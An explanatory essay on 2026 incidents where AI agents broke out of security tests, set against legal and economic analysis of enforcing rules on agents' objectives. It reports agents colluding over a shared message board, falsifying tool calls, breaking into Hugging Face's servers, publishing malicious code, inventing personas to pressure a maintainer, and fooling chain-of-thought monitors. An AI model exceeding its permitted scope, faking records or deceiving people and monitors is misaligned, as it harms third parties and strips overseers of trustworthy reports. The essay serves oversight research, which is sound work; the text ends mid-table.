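OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden flag to prove it got in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, trace the attack to a fault in this test. An estimated 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but on 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared service that supplied them with software.

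Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking in. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI was running no such check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting its flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to get past the check they expected.

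Some agents were looking for clues about the scorer on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI says it discovered the activity on 19 July, but it had earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages this way in May, and on 27 June its responders linked unusual traffic to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it.

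### What the investigators had

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits, and had:

- about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long
- a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files
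- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- about $400,000 of free API credits, which they used to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the material.

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so investigators could not question it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. When they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, they found that these transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, which let the investigators discover that agents had falsified some of the actions in their transcripts. An earlier AI search for deception had missed this.

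To estimate how much was still missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that posted it. They found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases and the likely sender in six more. With one failure in 100, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from agents outside the set is just under 5%. Most of the transcripts also had gaps, so they put their coverage of activity on the board at a little over 90%. The transcripts didn't record the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, with a typical error of about 12 seconds and a worst case of about nine hours.

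### How strong the evidence is

The main findings do not all rest on equally good evidence.

| Finding | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | The board's own entries, traced to transcripts | Strong |
| Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers | Transcripts, and accounts from both companies | Strong |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of every transcript, with some human checks | Good, but the number is approximate |
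| Agents knew the attack was outside their task | Explicit statements in a sample of 10–30 transcripts | Good for the agents that wrote them |
| Agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for 100 agents, which nobody had time to check in detail | Moderate |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | AI searches that found few examples | Weak |

The findings about actions are generally stronger than those about objectives. But the two kinds of evidence are harder to separate than they appear, because the figure of 700 also depends on an AI model's judgement about what counts as joining.

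### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The instructions are enough to support this description, since they allowed each agent to use only the specified flaw. But comparing the agents' actions with their assigned objective doesn't show what they were pursuing instead.

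Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
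| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other runs for about 30%.

This changed the accepted explanation. Soon after the attack, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. An agent would download the same private datasets for either reason. The actions give one clue, since the agents already had the flags and many were confident that no legitimate solution existed. But the best evidence is the agents' reasoning, which reveals their false belief about the scorer. Without knowing about that belief, an auditor would struggle to explain why an agent with the right answer spent days attacking another company.

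Still, the finding that the agents acted "mainly to learn about the scorer" is less certain than it looks from the figure of 97 out of 100. Almost every agent had both of the top two reasons, and their ranking depends on the 60–30 split, which Wijk and colleagues say was often ambiguous. It is safer to say that the agents wanted to pass the test by any route they could find.

Even that leaves more than one latent objective. Reward-seeking is the obvious candidate, but some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt and would help only the others. One of these agents had plenty of its budget left but went ahead because it thought the scorer would disqualify it anyway. Another, which expected to pass, set up a similar experiment but removed it minutes before submitting its answer, to protect its own result. Both choices fit an agent that puts its own score first and helps others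 when this does little harm to that score. They also fit an agent with a general habit of cooperating, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work together in certain cases. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to give agents with a good chance of passing many opportunities to help others in ways that would hurt their own results, which nobody could do with a deactivated model.

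The agents also had limits on what they would do for a score. One refused to take part in the attack, and another talked the group out of emailing a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. Many wrote that the attack was out of bounds but carried on. "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope," one reasoned. "However task impossible, peers doing it." The searches found between three and six agents that thought about alerting a human, but none did.

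### Falsified actions, candid reasoning

The investigation also found evidence that an agent's actions are not always easier to audit than its objectives. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or result was not the real one. The agents' reasoning was often a better guide to what had happened than these records, because the agents openly discussed what they were faking and why. They wanted to fool an imagined scorer, and in the cases the investigators saw, they did not mention fooling people.

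The models made no comparable effort to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer that read the transcripts could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why, but one possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the models may have learned to disregard whether a scorer could see them. If so, an auditor can't count on agents to reason as openly when they expect someone to judge their reasoning.

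The falsified calls that the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good enough forgery could not be detected from the transcript.

An investigator can check a transcript's account of an agent's actions against other records, such as Hugging Face's server logs or another agent's account of the same event. The message board is a weaker check, because agents had gained administrator access to its host system before OpenAI copied the board. The chain of thought was almost the only source on the agents' motives. If the agents had falsified it, the investigators would have known that an attack took place but had little idea why.

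### What the investigation left open

After the incident, METR proposed questions that investigators should try to answer when agents misbehave, as The Decoder describes. Some concern the behaviour itself: which models took part, under what conditions, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Others concern causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. To answer them, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also see what happens when a developer retrains a model without some of that data.

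The Hugging Face investigation covered only part of this list.

| Open question | Why it stayed open | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Outside the agreed scope | Training records and retraining experiments |
| Would the agents have done worse elsewhere? | Outside the agreed scope, and the main model was unavailable | Running the model in other situations |
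| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Outside the agreed scope | Transcripts from other dates and tests |
| Did GPT-5.6 Sol mislead the investigators? | In scope but unresolved | Analysis by an unrelated model, and more reading by people |
| Did agents falsify records too well to be noticed? | In scope but unresolved | Independent records, where they exist |

Nobody has shown that any of these questions is unanswerable. OpenAI offers one lead on training, which is that the research model was in training while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. That doesn't prove the model learned the behaviour there. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack, none of eight production Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in a way that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. Cheating in training can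 evidently lead to this kind of attack, though that may not be what happened at OpenAI.

The doubt about GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis affects claims about motives more than claims about actions. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues caught no outright lies but are not confident that they would have. A person can confirm that an agent posted a message by searching for it, but to confirm that the agent's main motive was to understand the scorer, they would have to read millions of tokens and make a judgement.

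OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from redactions they point out. They also admit that in some judgement calls they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, praised their work but criticised OpenAI's terms, and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. The criticism matters most for the findings about motive, because Hugging Face can check what happened on its own servers but has to take the three researchers' word for what the agents were thinking.

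### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in which the agents' beliefs were harder to establish. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 10 runs are not independent evidence of how often models do this, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

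In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI concludes that the agent was trying to solve the exercise and that deception was a by-product. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, which could explain why it looked beyond the permitted options. But agents also did this in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

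The agent's beliefs are less clear. AISI cannot say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and calls its own evidence mixed. When somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered switching to a new identity. It may have done this because it knew it had done wrong, or because it took the maintainer for a character in the exercise and needed that character to accept the code.

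So the same log is consistent with an agent that will deceive real people to finish a task and with one that will deceive only people it believes to be fictional. A company thinking of using the model would care a great deal about the difference. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulation, Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were not real, which suggests a third possibility, that the agent believed whatever allowed it to continue.

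### What Anthropic's models believed

Anthropic has gone furthest in testing that possibility. In July it attributed the three break-ins by Claude models during its security tests to the models' mistaken belief that the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

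| Model | What it appeared to believe | What its behaviour suggested it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | That the internet was simulated, despite strong evidence against this | To finish the task, even at the risk of real harm |
| Unreleased research model | That it was in a replica of the internet, after biased tests | To finish, though it would stop if offered a way out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | That the target was real and it had permission | To finish, within what it took to be its permission |
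| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | That the targets belonged to the exercise | To stop: it tried to abandon the task eight times |

Mythos 5 published the malicious package on PyPI. To test whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgment that the systems were real.

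Anthropic then replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Telling the model outright that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

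This is much better evidence of the model's objectives than its own account. If the belief that nothing was real had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer. The model seems to have tolerated some risk of real harm, but not certain harm. Its tendency to continue what it was already doing also mattered. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

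It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 believed its own claim that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic described its question about real-world harm as a private note that no operator would read, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. In 19% of the actions where the model called the environment simulated, the output of natural language autoencoders included some indication that it was real. Anthropic treats the autoencoder result as weak evidence.

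Opus 4.7's behaviour depended instead on whether it believed access was allowed. It recognised that its target was a real company, and it continued in about two-thirds of replays whether or not Anthropic added more evidence of this. When Anthropic added a notice forbidding access to the system, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of what remained was reading rather than attacking. A direct instruction not to access the target brought it to zero.

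The unreleased research model's log makes it look more careful than it was. The model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack, which an auditor could easily take as proof that it would not knowingly harm a real target. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It was not determined to attack either. When Anthropic told it that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target.

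The reasoning exposed falsified actions in the Hugging Face intrusion, but these cases support trusting actions over reasoning. In the Mythos 5 incident, the reasoning hid the significance of genuine actions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no harm was taking place. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%.

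Anthropic also looked for the cause in training, which the Hugging Face investigators had not been allowed to do. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked and one without them. It released the version without the exercises because staff found it more usable. In a later experiment, a version with a wider range of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the problem, but it has not found a single root cause. It has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened.

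## Whether a restriction can be enforced without being verified

The investigators of the July incidents had far more evidence than most auditors will ever get, and they still could not say for certain what the agents were after. If that is the best anyone can do, the loyalty rule may seem pointless. The argument that it is has four steps:

1. Enforcing a rule requires detecting breaches of it.
2. Whether an agent has breached a rule about objectives depends on its latent objective.
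3. No present method reliably establishes an agent's latent objective.
4. So nobody can currently enforce a rule about objectives.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them has exceptions.

### Preventing breaches without detecting them

Permissions can enforce the payment rule without anyone checking for breaches, but they can't enforce the loyalty rule, because they don't change the agent's aims. They can still limit the harm from a bad objective. If the purchasing agent can order only from 20 approved suppliers, an agent pursuing better reviews has fewer ways to get them by acting against the company's interest.

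Training is the closest thing to prevention for objectives. A developer who gives an agent a good objective has prevented a breach of the loyalty rule, even if nobody can measure the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the model's underlying alignment the main lever for avoiding harm from misaligned behaviour in a large release, with no substitute. That is plausible, since an agent with good aims should also behave well in situations that no rule anticipated.

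Shaping an objective without checking the result counts as enforcement only if the developer knows that the method works. A doctor who vaccinates a child doesn't usually test the child's blood afterwards, but relies on trials in which researchers verified the method by counting infections among thousands of people. Training for good objectives has no such trials behind it, because nobody can tell in which models it has worked. Developers can, however, run trials of conduct.

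### One added sentence

After the July incident at AISI, researchers there built a simulation to test whether other models would do the same thing (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). They gave each model a difficult hacking exercise. In the main tests, the model also saw a summary of its earlier work, in which every attempt had failed. The internet seemed to have been left accessible by accident. Other language models simulated the responses to every command, so no real system was at risk. The researchers also switched off OpenAI's filters for blocking cyberattacks.

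The researchers tested whether the models would try a supply-chain attack, which here means slipping malicious code into open-source software that the target uses. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still struggling to create a fake account, so the true rates may be higher.

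The instructions listed the parts of the simulated network that were in scope. One sample prompt also ruled out the agent's own part of the network and the computer that scored the exercise, but didn't mention the internet. The researchers then added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The system card gives results from an earlier, larger run in which AISI explicitly ruled out internet access.

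| GPT-6 Astra's attacks | Internet not mentioned | Scope spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Ten scenarios that most often led to attacks | 26 of 50 (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |
| Earlier, larger run | 60 of 499 (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

A clearer rule about actions cut Astra's attacks by about 84% in the hardest scenarios and 97% in the larger run, and this did not require knowing its latent objective. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that attempted 10,000 such exercises would still attack about 40 times, and only a barrier such as a sealed network would stop those attacks. AISI also recommends sealed environments and monitoring, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

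Astra often wrote about whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave its suspicion that they were as a reason to attack. It misread the evidence at least once, dismissing a file's fingerprint as fake for having 63 characters when it had 64. These suspicions make the absolute rates hard to apply to real use. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more reliable because both used the same scenarios, although the extra sentence may also have changed how real the exercise seemed.

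OpenAI's own trial, unlike AISI's, suggested that Astra respects limits better than its predecessor, Sol. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. A developer with only that result would have concluded that training had made the model more careful, and one with only AISI's result would have concluded the opposite. Both results may be right for the conditions tested. Shaping can count as enforcement for conduct that somebody has measured in conditions like those of real use. For other conduct, the developer may have good reason to expect compliance but hasn't confirmed it.

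### How courts manage without reading minds

Courts often have to decide what someone intended, and they can't observe it either. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) describes two ways the law deals with this. One is to ascribe an intention. If someone acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to follow, American tort law treats that person as having intended it. The other is to ignore the actual intention and apply an objective standard. For example, a driver is negligent if a reasonable person would have driven more carefully.

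Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In cases where courts would have to decide whether a human acted knowingly or recklessly, they propose that courts decide instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

In the case of the missing rotor, this would spare the auditor the hardest question, whether the agent was careless or protecting its score. The agent would be treated as having intended the manager to believe the order was correct, because that is the foreseeable consequence of leaving the mistake out of the note. Under the objective standard, a court would ask whether the company and the developer had done enough to make the agent report mistakes it had evidence of. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing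 a person with a program. For example, a firm that uses AI to do a trustee's work would owe its clients the same high standard of care as a human trustee.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law doesn't treat people this way all the time because it protects their liberty. An American public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was, because otherwise people would keep quiet for fear of making honest mistakes. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required similar proof about the state of mind of people prosecuted for online threats. Programs have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit. The people who build them might, which is a reason to ask those people for reasonable care rather than perfection.

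Ayres and Balkin wrote that AI agents lack intentions in the human sense, "at least the ones we currently have". In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on later experiments in which agents kept to goals and developed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. The two proposals describe the agent differently, but a court could reach a decision under either one without establishing a latent objective.

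A rule that mentions intent can be enforceable even though nobody can read an agent's aims, but courts mostly act after something has gone wrong. Suppose a purchasing agent has bought well for a year only because a manager was scoring its notes. All the foreseeable consequences of its actions have been good, so a court has no basis for presuming a bad intention. The company wanted a loyalty rule in order to know what would happen in the first week without scores, but a court would look instead at what has already happened. For the company's preventive purpose, whether the agent is in breach still depends on its latent objective.

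### What a weak test can justify

The premise that no method *reliably* establishes an objective doesn't define how reliable a method has to be, which depends on what someone plans to do with the result.

Suppose 5% of models have a bad objective, and a test catches 60% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The table shows the results if a regulator tests 1,000 models.

| | Bad objective | Good objective | Total |
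|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of 125 flagged models, 30 (24%) have a bad objective. This is almost five times the original 5%, so the test is informative, but the odds are still about 3.2 to 1 that a flagged model is fine.

Given those odds, a response is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent in a bad model is more than 3.2 times what it would cost in a good one. More testing and narrower permissions usually meet this condition easily. For example, if lowering the purchasing agent's limit from £5,000 to £500 costs the company £1,000 a month in managers' time, the change is worthwhile when a disloyal agent would otherwise waste more than £3,200 a month.

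A flag does not justify accusing the developer of breach of contract, claiming damages or banning the model permanently, because the accuser would be wrong three times out of four. A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. A flag would meet that standard only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about 3.2% of good models, and it would be right 95% of the time only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about 1 in 600. A second flag from an equally accurate test would raise the probability to about 65% if the two tests made their mistakes independently. Repeating the same test would probably raise it less.

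Developers already act on evidence like this. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests raised concerns, the Financial Express reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes acted without the user's permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for reporting its actions accurately. Because OpenAI was deciding about its own product, at its own expense, it could act on a suspicion that might not have satisfied a court, without establishing what the model was pursuing.

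A regulator could also try to use a weak test as a deterrent by charging developers £1 million for every flag. A developer with a good model would pay £100,000 on average and one with a bad model £600,000, so developers would have a £500,000 reason to avoid bad objectives. But the charge would be unfair, because 76% of those who paid would have done nothing wrong, and it would give developers the same reason to train their models to pass the test. If this reduced the share of bad models that the test caught from 60% to 10%, good and bad models would be equally likely to be flagged, and a flag would not be evidence of bad objectives.

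### Hidden effort and hidden type

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, mostly among people. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent to act on its behalf, but their interests differ.

Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) considers a principal who cannot observe an agent's actions and so cannot write a contract about them. If the principal could observe them, a "forcing contract" would be enough. The agent would get the agreed pay for taking the agreed action and a penalty for anything else. When the principal observes only the result, pay has to depend partly on luck, which a risk-averse agent dislikes and which weakens the incentive. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman maintains a machine whose owner sees only how long it keeps running. Under the best contract available, he puts in half the effort he would if the owner could watch him.

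Holmström also proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. *Contract Theory* (2016), written by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences when he and Oliver Hart won the economics prize, specifies that a signal has value unless the existing evidence already contains everything it reveals about the action. This supports using weak tests. But in Holmström's model the agent can change the signal only by changing its action, whereas a developer can train a model to look good on a particular test.

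An employer's classic problem is hidden action, which means it can't see how much effort a worker makes. The company with a logged purchasing agent has nearly the opposite problem. It can see almost everything the agent does, so it can use forcing contracts for payments, but it can't see which kind of agent it has. Economists call this problem hidden type, and the Academy treats it as a separate subject from hidden action. An insurer faces it when careful and reckless drivers apply for the same policy.

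If the company's contract could specify the right action for every situation, a score-seeking agent that always followed it would be just as useful as a loyal one. The agent's type matters only where the contract is vague or doesn't cover the situation, so the harder it is to write complete rules about actions, the more the company needs to know about the agent's objectives.

One way to learn someone's type is to offer a choice that different types will make differently. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. Suppose graduates earn £40,000 more over their first few years, and that a degree costs an able student £20,000 in money and effort but a less able one £60,000. Only the able students will get degrees, because a less able student would spend more on pretending to be able than they would gain. Employers can therefore identify the able students without measuring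 ability directly.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) suggest in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that an AI system's willingness to ask for human input might indicate that it is aligned. A badly aligned system loses more by being overruled than a well-aligned one, because the human's choice will be further from its own. They warn that counting the requests would not be enough, since a system could ask only about decisions where the answer made little difference to it.

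The signal failed in another way in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. In the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated message telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, yet they attacked less often. Asking had very little downside for Astra, because no answer was going to stop it. The company would learn more from its purchasing agent's requests if the agent had to wait for a person to reply.

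### What the parties know and a court does not

Contract theorists distinguish facts the parties can observe from facts a court can verify. As the Academy points out, an employer may see exactly what an employee did and still be unable to prove it to a judge.

The loyalty rule has this problem. The manager may be quite sure that the agent writes to impress, and the developer, which can read the raw chain of thought, may be even more sure. But a judge would have to rely on experts who disagreed about what the notes and the reasoning meant. The developer also sees more of the evidence than the manager does, and has a reason not to share it.

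When a contract can't depend on a fact because nobody can verify it, the usual remedy is to decide who has the right to act when that fact is in doubt. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Hart and his collaborators with showing that carefully allocated decision rights can substitute for rewards that a contract cannot specify. A company using an AI agent could reserve the right to suspend it, narrow its permissions or end the contract without paying a penalty, without proving anything about the agent's objective. Employers do something similar when they hire people for a trial period.

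This is a real form of enforcement, since a suspected breach has a consequence, but the cost of leaving or a lack of information can make it ineffective. If replacing the agent would cost £200,000, the developer knows the company will put up with a good deal of score-seeking. On information, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which also requires the necessary information. A manager who may veto any purchase but can't tell one rotor from another has only formal authority.

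Reputation can also help. Companies that stop using an agent tell others why, and a developer that expects to sell to the same customers for years has a reason to care about complaints that nobody could prove in court.

### The gaps in rules about actions

A company can enforce the payment rule perfectly and still lose the money the rule was meant to protect, even though rules about actions have looked better than rules about objectives.

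Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts are always incomplete, and that the rewards developers give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. The people who write them cannot foresee every situation, and covering even those they do foresee takes time. Some terms cost too much to enforce, and others concern facts that a court could not verify. In one of their examples, even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models, which can encounter far too many situations to list.

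People cope with incomplete contracts because they fill the gaps in similar ways. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and does not mention vases. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it because she knows she could lose money, her job or her colleagues' good opinion if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. They conclude that AI systems need a way to consult the laws and customs that supply these unwritten terms.

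Language models have since learned a great deal about those terms, but they don't always follow them. GPT-6 Astra frequently discussed the scope of its exercise, and sometimes attacked a target after classifying it as out of scope. The reasons it gave included that the attack was designed to be harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it and that no other route was left. Astra could evidently identify the limits, but unlike the worker in the example, who gives weight to the vase, it gave them too little weight when the task was going badly.

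The sentence AISI added is a good way to close this kind of gap because it forbids anything the author forgot to mention. According to OpenAI, the prompt in the real July exercise also listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. The purchasing company could likewise give its agent a list of approved suppliers and types of equipment. The agent would then sometimes have to stop and ask about a harmless purchase that nobody had thought to include.

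An agent can also comply with the list and still defeat its purpose. In another of AISI's simulations, the owner of a software project required contributors to submit every change for review. Astra planned to submit its change as required and then publish the software from its own unreviewed copy. In its reasoning, Astra described this as "within letter". The purchasing agent could do something similar by ordering a £4,900 microscope that the laboratory doesn't need but that makes for an impressive note.

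Such gaps matter much more when the agent has a bad objective. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to fill a request, 100 of them are bad for the company, and its rules forbid 99 of those. An agent that chose at random would make a bad choice 10% of the time without the rules and about 0.1% of the time with them. But if the one bad option the rules missed also earns the best review, an agent that cares only about its score will choose it every time, even if it has no wish to harm the company. Rules that worked almost perfectly with a well-meaning agent can therefore fail completely with another, and the company could not have foreseen this from its experience with the first.

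Limits on total damage are more reliable than rules that describe wrongdoing, because whoever sets them doesn't have to predict what an agent might try. An agent that can spend no more than £20,000 a month can waste no more than that, whatever its objectives. A right to return equipment within 30 days limits losses in the same way. Neither helps much if the harm isn't financial, such as false experimental results caused by an unsuitable rotor.

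Companies can also give workers less reason to look for gaps. In work that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise, Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a strong reward for a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Mechanics who are paid for each completed repair may recommend repairs that nobody needs. In his prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström described how his work had moved from pay for performance towards these broader problems and the non-financial tools that firms use to manage them.

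The weekly score for the agent's notes is this kind of reward, because it measures how persuasive a note is rather than how good the purchase was. If the company or the developer trains the agent on those scores, giving them less weight might improve the agent's loyalty more than another rule about payments would.

### Who pays the penalty

A fine deters a company because the company wants to keep its money, whereas a model has no money to lose. A developer can retrain the model or shut it down, but this is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing an offender, and it deters other models only if they learn about it and care. Even an agent that responds to the prospect of a penalty may try to evade it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did when they expected to be disqualified.

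Penalties therefore have to fall on people and organisations. Ayres and Balkin describe three ways to hold them responsible. Those who use an agent can be liable for what it does on their behalf, as employers often are for their employees. They can also be liable for training or supervising it carelessly. Those who host a program for others can be liable if it creates foreseeable risks that they did not reasonably reduce. If, for example, one firm trains the model, another adapts it and a third sells the finished service, the duty of each depends on its role. If the purchasing agent ordered a centrifuge, the company could not escape the contract by arguing that it didn't know what its agent was doing.

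Authorities can fine a developer for a harmful incident without identifying the objective behind it, but they still have to detect the incident. If the fine is £2 million and the developer has only a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is £200,000, and the threat alone won't persuade it to spend £500,000 on better training.

Of the standards that Ayres and Balkin say could apply, strict liability does the most to avoid the need to verify an objective. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. A court has to establish that the agent caused harm, but not what the agent was pursuing or how carefully the developer trained it. The developer then has a strong reason to find out about the agent's objectives, because it pays if it is wrong about them, and it also has the best access to the evidence. This incentive is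 weakest for the largest harms, since a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Even a developer that wants to fix an objective may have no reliable way to do it.

Another approach is to rely less on penalties. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws themselves. That could help where the law has nobody to punish, and it would fill some of the gaps in a company's own rules with terms that legislators and courts have already worked out. But it is another form of shaping, so somebody would have to test whether an agent still obeys the law when doing so would keep it from finishing a task. Instructions alone did not ensure obedience in Astra's case, since it made four attacks in 49 runs after the instructions had ruled them out.

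Enforcement is hardest when nobody can find a responsible person. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that the question of enforcement matters more than whether AI agents should be legal persons. The law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but all of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could locate, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act with no identifiable human in that position, for example if someone downloads a model and runs it through stolen accounts. Fines and lawsuits cannot reach such an agent, but a bank can still refuse its payment and a software registry can reject its package without knowing who sent it or why.

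## What laws and developers check in practice

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have placed duties on companies that build or use AI systems. Depending on the duty, checking compliance means examining a record of actions, test results, or a company's own statements about its model.

| Rules | What somebody has to check | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
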